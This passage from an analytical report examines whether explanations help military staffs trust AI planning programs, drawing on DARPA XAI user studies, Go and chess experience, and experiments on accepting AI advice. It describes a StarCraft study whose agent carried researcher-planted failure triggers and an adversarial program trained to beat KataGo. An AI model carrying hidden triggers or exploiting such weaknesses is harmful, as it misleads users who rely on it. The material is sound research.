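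| Autonomy | Which future missions to delegate to the system | Oregon State, PARC, Carnegie Mellon |
| Both | Both | UC Berkeley, Charles River Analytics, UCLA |

Participants in both tracks did tasks other than choosing between courses of action. In the autonomy track, an operator would review what a simulated drone had done on one mission, read the drone's explanation, and decide how to use the drone on the next mission. A battalion commander at the river would want the explanation before the attack. The autonomy studies are therefore more relevant to understanding when a system fails than why it recommended north.

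A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. DARPA asked it to summarize existing theories and turn them into a computational model that could predict how good an explanation would be, so that developers could test explanations in software before showing them to anyone. The program's managers later acknowledged that building the computational model had not been feasible. The team instead produced a descriptive model, in which an explanation changes the user's mental model, a better mental model improves performance, and trust becomes more appropriate as a result. This gave the other teams a list of things to measure, but they still had to run an experiment to find out whether a particular explanation helped.

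The Naval Research Laboratory ran the evaluation. Its framework compared people using a system with full, partial or no explanations, and people using a conventional system that could not produce explanations. The teams were to measure users' satisfaction, their understanding of the system, their performance, and whether they knew when to trust it.

DARPA had planned to give all the teams common test problems in the second phase, but dropped the idea because the managers came to think that varied problems would teach them more. The laboratory instead developed a scoring system to judge how well each team had designed its user study. The scoring probably improved the studies, but without common problems nobody could rank the eleven teams' methods against each other.

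### Eighteen people watch Amidar

Charles River Analytics, a research company in Massachusetts, led the team whose Amidar agent turned out to have memorized its moves. The company then gave up on explaining each move and tried to show users how far they could trust such an agent. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Druce, Harradon and Tittle, 2021) describes the interface. One graph tracked the error in the agent's estimate of its future score and the distance between the current situation and the nearest one in its training as the game went on. Other panels showed what would happen if someone moved the player or altered the board. A panel had a green border if the agent would still earn more than 75 percent of its usual score, and a red one if it would earn less.

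Eighteen people watched three agents play, some with this interface and some with a plainer one. On a five-point scale, average trust was 3.32 with explanations and 2.6 without. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.058), although the researchers' summary describes it as significant. Acceptance of the interface was significantly higher with explanations, at 4.02 compared with 2.67. But the acceptance questions asked whether the interface would help someone understand the player, so the plainer interface's lower score is unsurprising.

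The participants also looked at 36 still frames and predicted how the agents would do. Those who had seen explanations did only slightly better. They liked the interface more, but there is little sign that they understood the agents better. The study had so few participants that it could have missed a modest improvement.

The error graph also had a practical problem. The software calculated the error by playing each game to the end and comparing the real score with the estimate. A headquarters could not calculate the error until the battle was over.

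### StarCraft with a sabotaged partner

The company's final, more ambitious study used StarCraft II, a video game in which players command armies in real time. Its explanation system was called CAMEL (Causal Models to Explain Learning). Druce and colleagues report that each player had two groups of five marines to defend a base against alien creatures, which arrived in waves of three from the edges of the map. The player could command both groups or hand one to an AI agent. Each surviving marine earned 20 points and an undamaged supply depot earned 100, so the maximum score for a wave was 300.

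The researchers made the agent fail in about a third of the waves by planting triggers in it, such as an enemy in the bottom left quarter of the map combined with an odd number of marines. When a trigger was present, the agent's marines stopped shooting and walked toward the enemy. Players therefore had a good reason to learn when to use the agent and when to keep control.

CAMEL explained the agent's actions after the fighting, because the team considered the agent too complex to explain in real time. A player could replay the game, pick any of the agent's actions from a timeline, and see which factors had driven it, such as the number of enemies in the top half of the map and the health of the marines. CAMEL could also describe what would have changed the action. In an example from Charles River Analytics, a user asks why the agent attacked, and the system answers that the agent would have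 retreated if a particular enemy had been 50 percent healthier.

Participants played alone, then with the unexplained agent, then with the agent after studying its explanations. Their understanding and scores improved after the explanations, but did not improve significantly from just playing alongside the agent. Players became better at choosing when to hand over a group. Many also learned to work around the faults, using their own marines to lure enemies out of the bottom left quarter to avoid setting off the trigger.

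This is fairly good evidence that explanations can improve how people use a learned agent, as well as what they say about it. A staff that found a similar fault in a planning program, such as ignoring floods, could use the program on dry ground and do its own planning near rivers.

Two features of the study probably made the explanations look more useful than they would be in a headquarters. The games with explanations came last, so practice may account for part of the improvement. The faults were also unusually easy to explain, because the researchers had written them as short rules and knew what a correct explanation would contain. Someone can learn a rule like "it fails with an odd number of marines" in a minute, but there was no such rule to find in the Amidar agent.

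An earlier version of the StarCraft study had limited success because its scenario needed a sophisticated agent with many kinds of behavior. People who knew nothing about AI could not learn enough about the agent in about an hour. The explanations worked after the researchers simplified the task. A program that plans for a battalion would be more like the original agent.

### "It is scared of the big enemies"

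The players had preconceptions about game AI before they saw the explanations. They had each played StarCraft II for 50 to 100 hours and were used to commercial game AI, which designers tune carefully to behave as players expect. After seeing the agent fail a few times, several players declared it terrible and were reluctant to use it again, although it did well in about two-thirds of the waves.

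Others attributed human motives to the agent. One said that it was "scared of the big enemies", and another that it got overwhelmed. A player described it as going after the biggest enemy and needing to be bailed out. The behavior behind such descriptions could be as simple as attacking the nearest enemy.

Some participants understood a correct explanation but rejected it. They told the researchers that it made no sense, because they could think of no reason for such a failure and no human player would fail that way. An officer could easily react the same way. Officers know the mistakes that tired or inexperienced planners make, so a true report that the program plans badly with an odd number of companies would sound like a bug in the explanation software.

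Druce and colleagues had to work hard to change these beliefs. An experimenter led each participant through the interface and repeatedly had them read explanations aloud and say what the explanations meant, before letting them explore alone. Sharply contrasting examples of good and bad play also helped. The study therefore tested a short training course built around explanations, and the result might have been weaker if participants had only seen a paragraph beside each decision.

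The researchers also suggest that a simpler, more consistent and less capable AI may make a better partner than a stronger one that people cannot predict. This is plausible for their game, where a player who doubts the agent can take over its marines. It is less clear for planning, because if the program is valuable for plans that the staff could not have produced, a simpler program might not produce them either.

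### No clear winner at Oregon State

The Oregon State team first compared two of the methods from the previous section, saliency maps and reward decomposition. *From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, by Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, describes an experiment with 124 people and a simple game. In the game, an agent controls a tank in the middle of four quadrants and chooses which one to attack. One group saw saliency maps, one saw bars showing the rewards the agent expected, one saw both, and one saw no explanation.

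Participants predicted each of 14 decisions by the agent before seeing the decision and any explanation of it. At the end of the two-hour session, they wrote down how they thought the agent worked, and the researchers graded the descriptions. Only the group that saw both kinds of explanation scored significantly higher than the group that saw none.

Reward bars helped people predict the agent's actions more than saliency maps did, but success varied widely from one decision to the next in every group, and the researchers saw no evidence that any group improved with experience. Someone could apparently learn to describe the agent better without becoming reliably better at predicting what it would do.

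Prediction may be a poor test, however. In a later study with 69 participants, Hamid, Dodge and colleagues warn that traditional ways of scoring predictions can produce misleading results. One difficulty is that a plain count of right answers gives the same score to someone who picks the agent's very close second choice and someone who picks its worst.

Dodge and colleagues suspected that people struggled to form a coherent picture of the agent because it lacked a coherent model of its world, so they built a new agent that had one. It played a game they made with StarCraft II's editor, in which two AI players buy units every 30 seconds and the units fight. Before each purchase, the new agent used a learned model to predict the results of different actions, arranged the predictions in a branching tree, and chose an action from the tree. Users could open the tree and trace the sequences of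 events that the agent had considered.

A tree like this reduces some of the worries about faithfulness, because the agent chooses its actions by searching it. A commander could use it to see what the program predicted the enemy would do after the battalion turned south. But networks still produce the predictions and the estimate of how good each future is, and the tree does not explain how they do so.

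Twenty-two students then tried to make sense of an agent. Half used the version with a tree, and half used a version that could not look ahead. The researchers counted remarks about the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanations. The group with the tree made 48 and the other group made 20. Ten of the 11 people with the tree made at least one such remark, compared with five of the 11 without it. However, a remark could draw on the explanation and still be wrong.

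### The after-action review

Watching these sessions, the team realized that participants had to invent a method for studying the agent while studying it. Dodge and colleagues adapted the after-action review, which the US Army devised in the 1970s, for judging AI agents. In an after-action review, a unit goes over what was supposed to happen, what actually happened, why, and what to do differently.

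A facilitator first explains the task and the agent's objective. At each decision under review, the person assessing the agent writes down what they think should happen, watches what happens, uses the explanation to say why it happened, and notes what they have learned. At the end, they draw lessons from all the decisions. Predicting first was meant to stop people from passively accepting whatever the agent did.

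In the final experiment, people who knew strategy games but not AI looked for faults in the agent's reasoning. It had ten real faults, which had arisen during training and were not planted by the researchers. Everyone saw the same explanations, but only one group used the review. Members of that group reported an average of 13.2 problems each, compared with 6.3 in the other group. They also found more of the ten real faults, and a larger share of their reports were correct.

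The explanations were identical, so the difference came from the procedure. This is one of the program's most useful results for a headquarters, because officers already know how to run an after-action review and could start without waiting for better software. Before opening the software's answer, a plans officer could write down the course of action they expect it to recommend, and why.

The experiment does not show how much the explanations contributed, because no group did the review without them. Even without explanations, officers who predicted the program's choices and compared them with the results of a wargame might find many of the same faults.

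### Findings across the teams

Turek, who managed the program from 2019, summarized its user studies in *Explainable AI (XAI)*. People preferred systems that explained their decisions over systems that gave decisions without explanations. Explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough that people needed help. They were most useful when the AI was wrong or the case was unusual. But interpreting them took mental effort, which could make people perform worse.

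The last of these findings fits the National Academies committee's view that people under pressure cannot absorb long explanations. The preference for systems that explain themselves is weaker evidence that explanations help than it sounds, because people may like such a system whether or not they use it any better.

The managers concluded that no single method of explanation would suit everyone. They compared a machine to a doctor, who would explain a diagnosis differently to a colleague, a patient and a review board. They thought a system that adapted its explanations to each reader was still well beyond the state of the art.

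They also revised their opinion of the trade-off in Gunning's chart. Guided Zoom, a technique from the Berkeley team, checks whether the part of a picture that led to a classification resembles the evidence the network learned from, and corrects the answer if it does not. Turek reports that it raised accuracy from 82.3 to 85.0 percent on pictures of birds, from 86.9 to 88.3 percent on dogs and from 87.5 to 88.9 percent on aircraft. The gains are small, but under a strict trade-off accuracy would have fallen. The software made these corrections without a person reading any explanation, so the result does not show that users make better decisions. It also comes from labeling pictures, and the method may not help an agent that plans a sequence of moves.

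In another project, Rutgers University and GE Healthcare used example images to show radiologists how an algorithm detected collapsed lungs. The radiologists could then predict the algorithm's answer better than they could identify the condition themselves. They had learned how the algorithm behaved, which was the aim, but a user who can predict an algorithm's recommendation may still not know whether the recommendation is right.

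The Berkeley team also let people advise a self-driving system through written rules. This improved safety and increased trust significantly more than explanations alone. The military equivalent would be a commander who tells the program to keep units off the paved road until the artillery has hit the ridge, and gets a new plan that follows that instruction. Commanders already change or combine their staffs' COAs in the same way. Being able to correct a system may be a better reason to trust it than hearing its explanations, but it could also make people feel more in control without making them better at spotting its mistakes.

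### What the program left untested

Of the 12,700 participants, about 10,800 took part without supervision, many through online services such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Researchers guided the other 1,900 through the experiments. Some studies recruited specialists, such as the radiologists, and PARC planned to evaluate its drone system with drone operators and analysts. But the two autonomy projects that came closest to military planning relied mainly on students and people who played strategy games. Few participants, if any, appear to have been commanders choosing a plan for their own troops.

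The tasks were also much smaller than those a battalion faces. A player who misjudged the CAMEL agent lost some points and could try again with the next wave. Participants did not have to write orders for absent subordinates, answer for casualties or guess whether an enemy was deceiving the program. They studied the agents at leisure, with replays and often an experimenter's help. The tutorial that corrected the CAMEL players' beliefs would be hard to fit into a night of planning.

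The quality of the agents more seriously limits what the program can show about strong but unexplained plans. The CAMEL agent failed in a third of its waves by design, the Amidar agents were brittle, and the Oregon State participants were looking for faults. In such cases, explanations are useful because they help people recognize when to reject the agent's advice. But if an agent usually plans better than its users, those who reject whatever they cannot follow will reject good advice. The program's best-documented autonomy studies did not test for that.

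### Druce on courses of action

When the program ended, DARPA collected its software in a public toolkit, XAITK. The toolkit's *Counterfactual Explanations for Enhancing Human-Machine Teaming* offers other researchers the StarCraft II map and CAMEL's review interface. The armed services also continued to fund the work. The Air Force Research Laboratory awarded Charles River Analytics a $1.8 million contract for RELAX, a system that explains deep reinforcement learning agents and adapts the explanation to the user. The US Navy awarded the company $3 million for EXTRA, which applies similar methods to Navy and Marine Corps mission planning.

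On a podcast in October 2025, Jeff Druce, who led the CAMEL papers, said that software can produce a complex COA almost instantly but that users "don't know what the reasoning process was", JED's *FTCN Replay* reports. He said that keeping a human in the loop requires some way to explain that process. If a program proposed an effective and previously unknown tactic in a real confrontation, he said, it would be hard to trust without the reasoning.

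Druce's evidence came from user studies for RELAX, which again used agents that did well in some situations and badly in others. People who received explanations understood the agents better, used them more effectively and trusted them more, and all three differences were statistically significant. These results support the claim that explanations help people use such agents. They provide little evidence about the unknown tactic, because testing that would require an agent with a better idea than its user's. Higher overall trust is also an ambiguous result when an agent sometimes performs badly. Druce said the goal was appropriate trust, not blind faith, and people's more effective use of the agents is better evidence of appropriate trust than their trust ratings.

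Druce, whose company's business includes developing AI explanations, expects the next five years to be more about learning to use AI than about technical breakthroughs, reasoning that people don't use things they don't trust. This prediction is about people's behavior, so it could be right even if some of the plans they distrusted were good.

### In the Moment

*Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) announced DARPA's next program on trust, In the Moment. It took a different approach, which was to study whether people will trust a machine that decides as a trusted human would. Turek also managed this program at the start. It began with battlefield triage, the choice of which casualties to treat first, because experienced medics disagree about such choices and there is no set of correct answers.

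DARPA's In the Moment program took its idea for evaluating algorithms from medical imaging. Radiologists often draw the edge of a tumor in slightly different places, so researchers accept an algorithm's line if it falls within the spread of the experts' lines. In the Moment gives trusted people a set of hard scenarios, measures the attributes behind their decisions, and scores how closely an algorithm's decisions match. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) describes this alignment score as a way to establish appropriate trust. In the planned test, triage professionals read decisions without knowing whether a person or a machine made them, then say which decision-maker they would delegate to.

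This work still includes explanations. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes one contractor's system, in which a language model rates how strongly each option reflects the chosen attributes and writes out its reasoning. A simple formula then picks the option closest to the target. A user can check the formula, but its result depends on the language model's ratings.

In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues tested the approach on 64 military medical personnel, who were much closer to the intended users than most of the Explainable AI program's volunteers. They measured four attributes of each participant, including how far the person favors casualties from their own unit and how much they weigh their own safety. Each participant then judged AI decision-makers that matched their own attributes to different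 degrees.

Participants trusted the AI more when it decided as they did, but the correlations were weak (0.22 and 0.23), and alignment accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in trust. Their preference was clearer when they had to choose between delegating to an AI aligned to a person's attributes and an unaligned one. They chose the aligned AI 85 percent of the time. Kitware also gives 85 percent as the target for the program's second phase, which began in April 2025 and extends the work to cybersecurity. Because participants had to choose one of the two AIs, the result doesn't show whether they would have delegated to either in an emergency.

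Alignment seems a reasonable basis for trust when the hard part of a decision is a conflict of values. A commander who would accept a slower crossing to save lives has good reason to want a program with the same priorities, and McVay and colleagues suggest future research on whether such agents could help people understand the trade-offs between courses of action. Alignment is less useful for judging whether the northern road is passable or the ridge weakly held, since a program can share a commander's priorities and be wrong about both. If a headquarters measured alignment by comparing the plans themselves, it would also give a lower score to any plan the commander would never have considered, even a good one.

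## How did chess and Go experts respond to strong moves they could not explain?

The best-known example of a good choice that experts would not have considered is a move in Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid, each trying to surround more territory. DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the move against the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Some experts thought it was a malfunction but soon came to admire it. By late 2017, professionals were copying other AlphaGo moves in tournaments without fully understanding them.

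Experts can evidently accept strong moves that come without an explanation, and learn from them. But Go players could easily test each move in a game with fixed rules, and a commander cannot test a plan that way.

### Move 37

On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a black stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's stones. Go players call this a shoulder hit. They rarely played one so far from the edge, because it lets the opponent take the territory underneath.

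Quartz's *It's not a human move* reports that the move was so at odds with Go tradition that some thought it must be a glitch. Fan Hui, a European champion who had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo and then advised its developers, was also puzzled at first. After about ten seconds, he saw how the stone worked with the 18 black stones already on the board. AlphaGo won, and a commentator quoted in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) called it "a beautiful, innovative game". Google DeepMind quotes Lee as saying that he had thought of AlphaGo as merely a machine that calculated probabilities, but that this move convinced him it was creative.

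AlphaGo had learned how people play from thousands of expert games, and it estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a human would choose this move, according to Google Arts & Culture. A separate part of the program, the value network, predicted who would win from a given position. Neither number explains the move's purpose. Plenty of terrible moves would also have a one in 10,000 chance, and a high chance of winning is the same uninformative explanation available for every action a DQN agent takes. The developers couldn't explain the move either. One of them, quoted in Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, said "we have no idea what moves it will come up with".

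The explanations now given for move 37 therefore come from people rather than from AlphaGo. Fan Hui's account may be sound Go analysis, but it isn't evidence of how AlphaGo chose the move. The win is also weak evidence of the move's strength, because another commentator blamed Lee's defeat on mistakes he made late in the game, when he was short of time.

Other surprising moves in the same match turned out differently. In the fourth game, AlphaGo answered a brilliant move by Lee with a plain mistake and lost. Early in the fifth, it made a move that looked like a similar mistake, but Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, wrote that it could have been a creative new idea. AlphaGo won that game. An expert watching live could not reliably tell whether a surprising move was a mistake or a creative new idea.

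Most of these experts were also spectators, who risked nothing by admiring move 37, and Lee was AlphaGo's opponent, so nobody had to decide whether to play the move on AlphaGo's advice. Losing to an unexplained move can also produce suspicion. When the chess program Deep Blue surprised world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, he accused its makers at IBM of cheating and maintained the charge for nearly 20 years, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*.

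### Guessing at a reason that may not exist

Even the world's top Go player could still misread a strange move in July 2026, when Shin Jinseo played three games against KataGo, a free program far stronger than any human. He received a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points, in each game. In *go lives*, the American Go teacher Nate Morse told Lantz that KataGo's opening move in the first game was so odd that Shin concluded the program was trying to exploit him instead of playing its best moves. Shin played too defensively, then too aggressively to make up for it, and lost.

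Morse doubts that the move had any such purpose. KataGo would almost never choose it with the settings used in that match, though a little randomness in its search could in theory have produced it. Shin may have changed his whole game in response to an accident.

According to a match report in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), when a program starts a fight or leaves a weak group of stones undefended, human opponents are almost certain that it has a follow-up ready, and this affects how they play. A staff that received an odd COA from a program with a good record might make the same assumption and stop looking for an error.

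Shin won the other two games. In the second he chose a long, complicated corner sequence that filled up space and protected his lead. Morse says Shin had memorized the right answers from KataGo itself.

### Learning by replaying variations

Professionals began copying the machines' moves soon after Lee's defeat. Nextgov's *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans* (2017) reported that they were using AlphaGo's unfamiliar openings in tournaments, including the three-three invasion, an early invasion of the corner. These openings had not yet led to consistent wins, perhaps because the players didn't know how best to follow them up. A battalion that copied the opening of a machine's plan would have the same difficulty once the enemy responded.

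Go players made better moves once they could run strong programs themselves. *Computers and chess masters* describes research by Choi and colleagues, who found that the quality of individual moves was fairly stable until a free engine appeared in early 2017. Move quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and leveled off in less than two years, about two points higher than before. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones. Players serving in the Korean Army, who had no access to the engine, did not improve significantly, while their peers outside the army did. This is good evidence that access to the engine caused the improvement.

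Shin and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million professional Go moves from 1950 to 2021. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, they found better moves and a remarkable increase in new openings in games from 2018 to 2021. New moves also became associated with higher quality.

A superhuman program judged the quality of those moves. Such programs beat every human, so their judgment is the best available, but a player who simply copied the engine would also score well. This makes it hard to separate understanding from imitation, even when a move is new to human Go, because the player may have copied it from an engine. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* notes that agreement between human moves and an engine's choices has risen steeply since 2017, which suggests that people copied some of the machine's solutions.

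Morse's account of studying with KataGo suggests that players do more than copy the engine's moves. He theorizes, for example, that a certain move would gain half a point, and plays it on the engine. If the engine's evaluation shows a three-point loss instead, he tries to work out why and tests a revised theory. KataGo doesn't provide reasons, so the player finds them by asking "what if?" many times, which is practical because testing each question takes almost no effort.

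KataGo estimates the final margin in points, which is how people judge a game of Go. Earlier engines mainly gave a chance of winning, and Morse says KataGo was immediately more useful for teaching. A planning program might similarly help a staff more by predicting hours and casualties than by giving each plan a single score, even if it explained nothing else.

Unexplained answers can also do harm. Morse finds that weaker players are now far too confident in a move if KataGo agrees with it, and that people who look at the answer first never form a question of their own. Shin Jinseo, by contrast, sometimes gives KataGo's recommendation in commentaries on his own championship games, calls it an error and prefers another move.

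### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

Replaying variations shows what a program does but not how it represents the board. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) examined the neural network of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned chess by playing itself, without human games. If the network contained nothing like human chess concepts, any explanation in a chess player's terms would be partly invented.

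The researchers used concepts that a computer can calculate for any position, such as whether a player still has both bishops. They wrote 116 of their own and took others from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine. For each concept they trained a probe, a simple formula that tries to predict the concept's value from the activity in one layer of the network:

g(z) = w · z + b

Here z is the list of activity values, w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. For yes-or-no concepts, the probe converts this sum into a probability. The team trained the probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on others. Such a simple formula can do well only if the layer already holds the information in an easily readable form. The team repeated this for every layer and at many stages of AlphaZero's training, and compared the results with those from probes on the raw board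 and on an untrained network.

The probes could at least partly reconstruct many human concepts from AlphaZero's network. For many of these concepts, accuracy stayed low until about 32,000 of the million training steps and then rose quickly. Accuracy also rose from layer to layer, but typically stopped rising about halfway through the network. AlphaZero had learned something like these concepts without any human examples. A planning network might therefore contain something like "the ridge dominates the road", even though no single number in it represents that.

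A successful probe shows a correlation, not that AlphaZero uses the concept to choose moves. Bush and colleagues could make the stronger claim about their Sokoban agent because they altered its internal plans and watched its behavior change. The match with human concepts can also weaken as a program improves. AlphaZero's representation of threats first became more like Stockfish's, then less like it as AlphaZero grew stronger, so human vocabulary may be worst at describing the most valuable part of a superhuman program.

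This study was also easier to do in chess than it would be in a military setting, because chess engines already contained formulas for many concepts, whereas nobody has a formula that identifies the decisive operation from a map of units.

### Teaching four world champions

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went looking for concepts that human games lack. Their method has four steps:

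1. Take a position and compare the line of play that AlphaZero prefers with a worse line that it also considered.
2. Find a direction v in the network's activity that scores at least as high on the good line as on the bad one at every move, so that v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻. Prefer the direction that uses the fewest elements of the network.
3. Train an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrate this concept. Keep the concept only if the weaker version then does better on new positions of the same kind.
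4. Keep the concept only if the patterns in AlphaZero's games describe it better than those in human games do.

The third step eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates, and the fourth removed 27.1 percent of the rest.

The researchers then tested 13 concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster solved a set of puzzles, saw AlphaZero's preferred continuations for them, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers never named the concepts or explained the moves. They counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

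| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to solving 24 of 51. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues give the average gain as 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because the spread of results across the 13 concepts implies at least 0.3. The gain is still probably more than chance, but the evidence is weaker than the reported error suggests.

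The study also had no comparison group. Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept and acknowledge that the later puzzles may have been easier, or that the grandmasters may simply have started looking for stranger moves. Even after the lesson, four of the best players in the world disagreed with AlphaZero on more than half of the puzzles.

One puzzle shows how the moves that follow a strong move can partly explain it. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The detour looks pointless until AlphaZero sacrifices its queen a few moves later. The sacrifice leaves White better, but White would be lost if Black's pawn had not advanced. A player can see the detour's purpose by playing through both versions.

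In these lessons, the grandmasters got no stated reasons for AlphaZero's moves, but they saw the moves it predicted for both sides and had decades of knowledge to help interpret them. A commander who receives only "go north" gets much less. A full sequence of moves, including the enemy's expected replies, would be closer to what the grandmasters saw, though a less expert reader might learn less from it.

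### KataGo's hidden weakness

Professionals could study KataGo for years and still have a poor idea of how it might fail. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The program practiced against a fixed copy of KataGo and needed less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. When KataGo examined ten million positions before each move, the program still won 72 percent of games.

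The attacking program lost even to amateurs, but it beat KataGo by luring it into letting a large ring-shaped group of its stones be captured, a danger that people handle easily. Human experts learned the trick and, without a computer's help, used it to consistently beat several superhuman programs, including some that the attacker had never trained against. A program can be better than every human in ordinary play and still have a simple weakness that an opponent can exploit repeatedly.

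Retraining has helped only partly. KataGo's developer added examples of the attack to its training, but Tseng and colleagues adapted the attack and won 65 percent of games against the December 2023 version. After the developer added the new examples too, another adapted attack won 56 percent of games against the May 2024 version, even though KataGo searched 16 times as many positions per move. Morse told Lantz that the well-known trick no longer worked by August 2026. Morse believes KataGo has many other weaknesses, probably harder for people to understand. He finds them uninteresting because the developer can train KataGo on each one. The results from 2023 and 2024 suggest that fixing a weakness this way can take several attempts.

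A person using KataGo as an adviser might well have noticed the threatened ring and overruled the program, which is a good argument for keeping an officer's judgment in the process. But anyone who overruled every recommendation that looked absurd would also have rejected move 37.

### What a commander lacks

A Go program trains on the exact game it will play, with the whole board in view, but a planning program trains in a simulator that relies on people's estimates of things like how fast tired soldiers march and how soon a defender gives up. An officer who tests a strange plan by running the simulator again will repeat any error in those estimates. The officer also cannot see all of the enemy's forces.

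Feedback is also slower and less clear in war than in Go. Shin's second game against KataGo lasted under five hours and ended with an exact score. A professional can try a new opening in many games a year, whereas a battalion may attack across a defended river only once in a war. If the attack succeeds, the plan may have been good or the enemy may have been weak. The program can run the battle millions of times, but only in a simulator.

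Of the advantages chess and Go experts have, a headquarters could most nearly reproduce the ability to check a line of play. Morse can get an answer from KataGo almost at once, while a staff's wargame takes hours and covers a few enemy responses. Faster software would let the staff ask more questions, but the answers would still depend on how the program models the enemy, who is not limited to a fixed set of legal moves.

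Mistakes also have worse consequences in war. A professional player who copied a bad opening lost a game. KataGo's developer learned of its weakness from researchers who published it, but an enemy who discovered how to lure a planning program into a bad attack would keep the method secret and use it when it mattered most.

Andrulis and colleagues argue that people often cannot test complex real-world strategies by experience, so trust in those strategies has to come from transparency and explanation. An explanation would help if it included claims an officer could check, such as that the enemy holds the ridge lightly. But Andrulis and colleagues concede that making a move like AlphaGo's move 37 predictable to an expert is far harder than anything explanation methods had managed. Those methods tend to depend on the expert already being able to judge the right action. Good explanations are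 therefore likely to be hardest to get for the plans that a commander most needs explained.

Headquarters could still study a planning program the way Go players studied theirs. In peacetime, a staff could give it hundreds of situations and learn its tendencies and some of its faults before having to rely on it, although this would not show whether a particular plan was sound. There is little experience to suggest how well this would work outside games. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* describes games as a rare example of machine-discovered strategies changing how people solve problems.

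## Do explanations help people judge advice or only make them follow it?

People who cannot test a machine's advice have to judge it partly by the reasons that come with it. In many experiments with civilians, explanations made people more willing to accept advice, including wrong advice. Explanations helped people tell good advice from bad mainly when they made the advice quicker to check.

### Counting right and wrong acceptances

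An experiment on advice needs at least three measures: how often people accept right advice, how often they accept wrong advice, and how often the person and the machine together reach the right decision.

Suppose officers make 100 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a bridge will carry a tank, and a program gives the right advice on 80 of them. Without explanations, the officers accept 90 percent of the right advice and 40 percent of the wrong advice. With explanations, they accept 95 percent of the right advice and 65 percent of the wrong advice.

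| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted, out of 80 | 72 | 76 |
| Wrong advice accepted, out of 20 | 8 | 13 |
| Wrong advice rejected, out of 20 | 12 | 7 |
| **All advice accepted** | **80** | **89** |
| **Correct decisions** | **84** | **83** |

The officers accept more advice but make one fewer correct decision, because they gain four correct decisions by accepting more right advice and lose five by accepting more wrong advice. They might still report on a questionnaire that they trusted the program more.

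The outcome also depends on how good the program is. The change in accuracy is

p·a − (1 − p)·b

where p is the share of advice that is right, a is the rise in acceptance of right advice and b is the rise in acceptance of wrong advice. Here it is 0.8 × 0.05 − 0.2 × 0.25, or −0.01. If the program were right 90 percent of the time, the same explanations would raise accuracy from 87 to 89 percent. The officers would be no better at spotting mistakes, and they would have scored 90 percent by accepting everything.

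Accuracy can therefore rise simply because people disagreed less often with a program that was more accurate than they were. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found this weakness in earlier studies that seemed to favor explanations. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51 percent of the time alone and 75 percent with an AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87 percent of the time.

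### Beer reviews and law-school questions

Bansal and colleagues wanted a fairer test, so they chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online and kept about 100 in each group after screening. Participants judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was positive or negative, or answered 20 logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The AI was right on 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the LSAT questions.

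One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw explanations. For reviews, these were highlighted words or phrases, and for LSAT questions, they were short arguments for the AI's answer. The researchers based the arguments on a test-preparation book and wrote one for every option, so wrong answers also came with reasonable-sounding arguments.

On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 percent of the time. They were right 89 percent of the time when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88 percent when they also saw an explanation of the answer. The person and the AI together did better than either one alone, but the explanation didn't improve accuracy further. Explanations also produced no significant gain on the other two tasks.

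The averages combined two opposite effects. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But on book reviews, people who saw explanations were about 5 percent more accurate when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes without help, which may have taught them to rely on the AI less.

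The comparison was demanding because a good confidence figure is already useful. For the reviews, Bansal and colleagues had adjusted the AI's confidence to match how often it was right. Developers of a planning program would struggle to do this without many real battles to compare with its predictions.

The team also tried showing people the argument for the second-best answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. They had to find the right answer as well as doubt the AI's. Similarly, a commander who rejects the northern plan at the river would still need a good plan to replace it.

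### The apartment with three bathrooms

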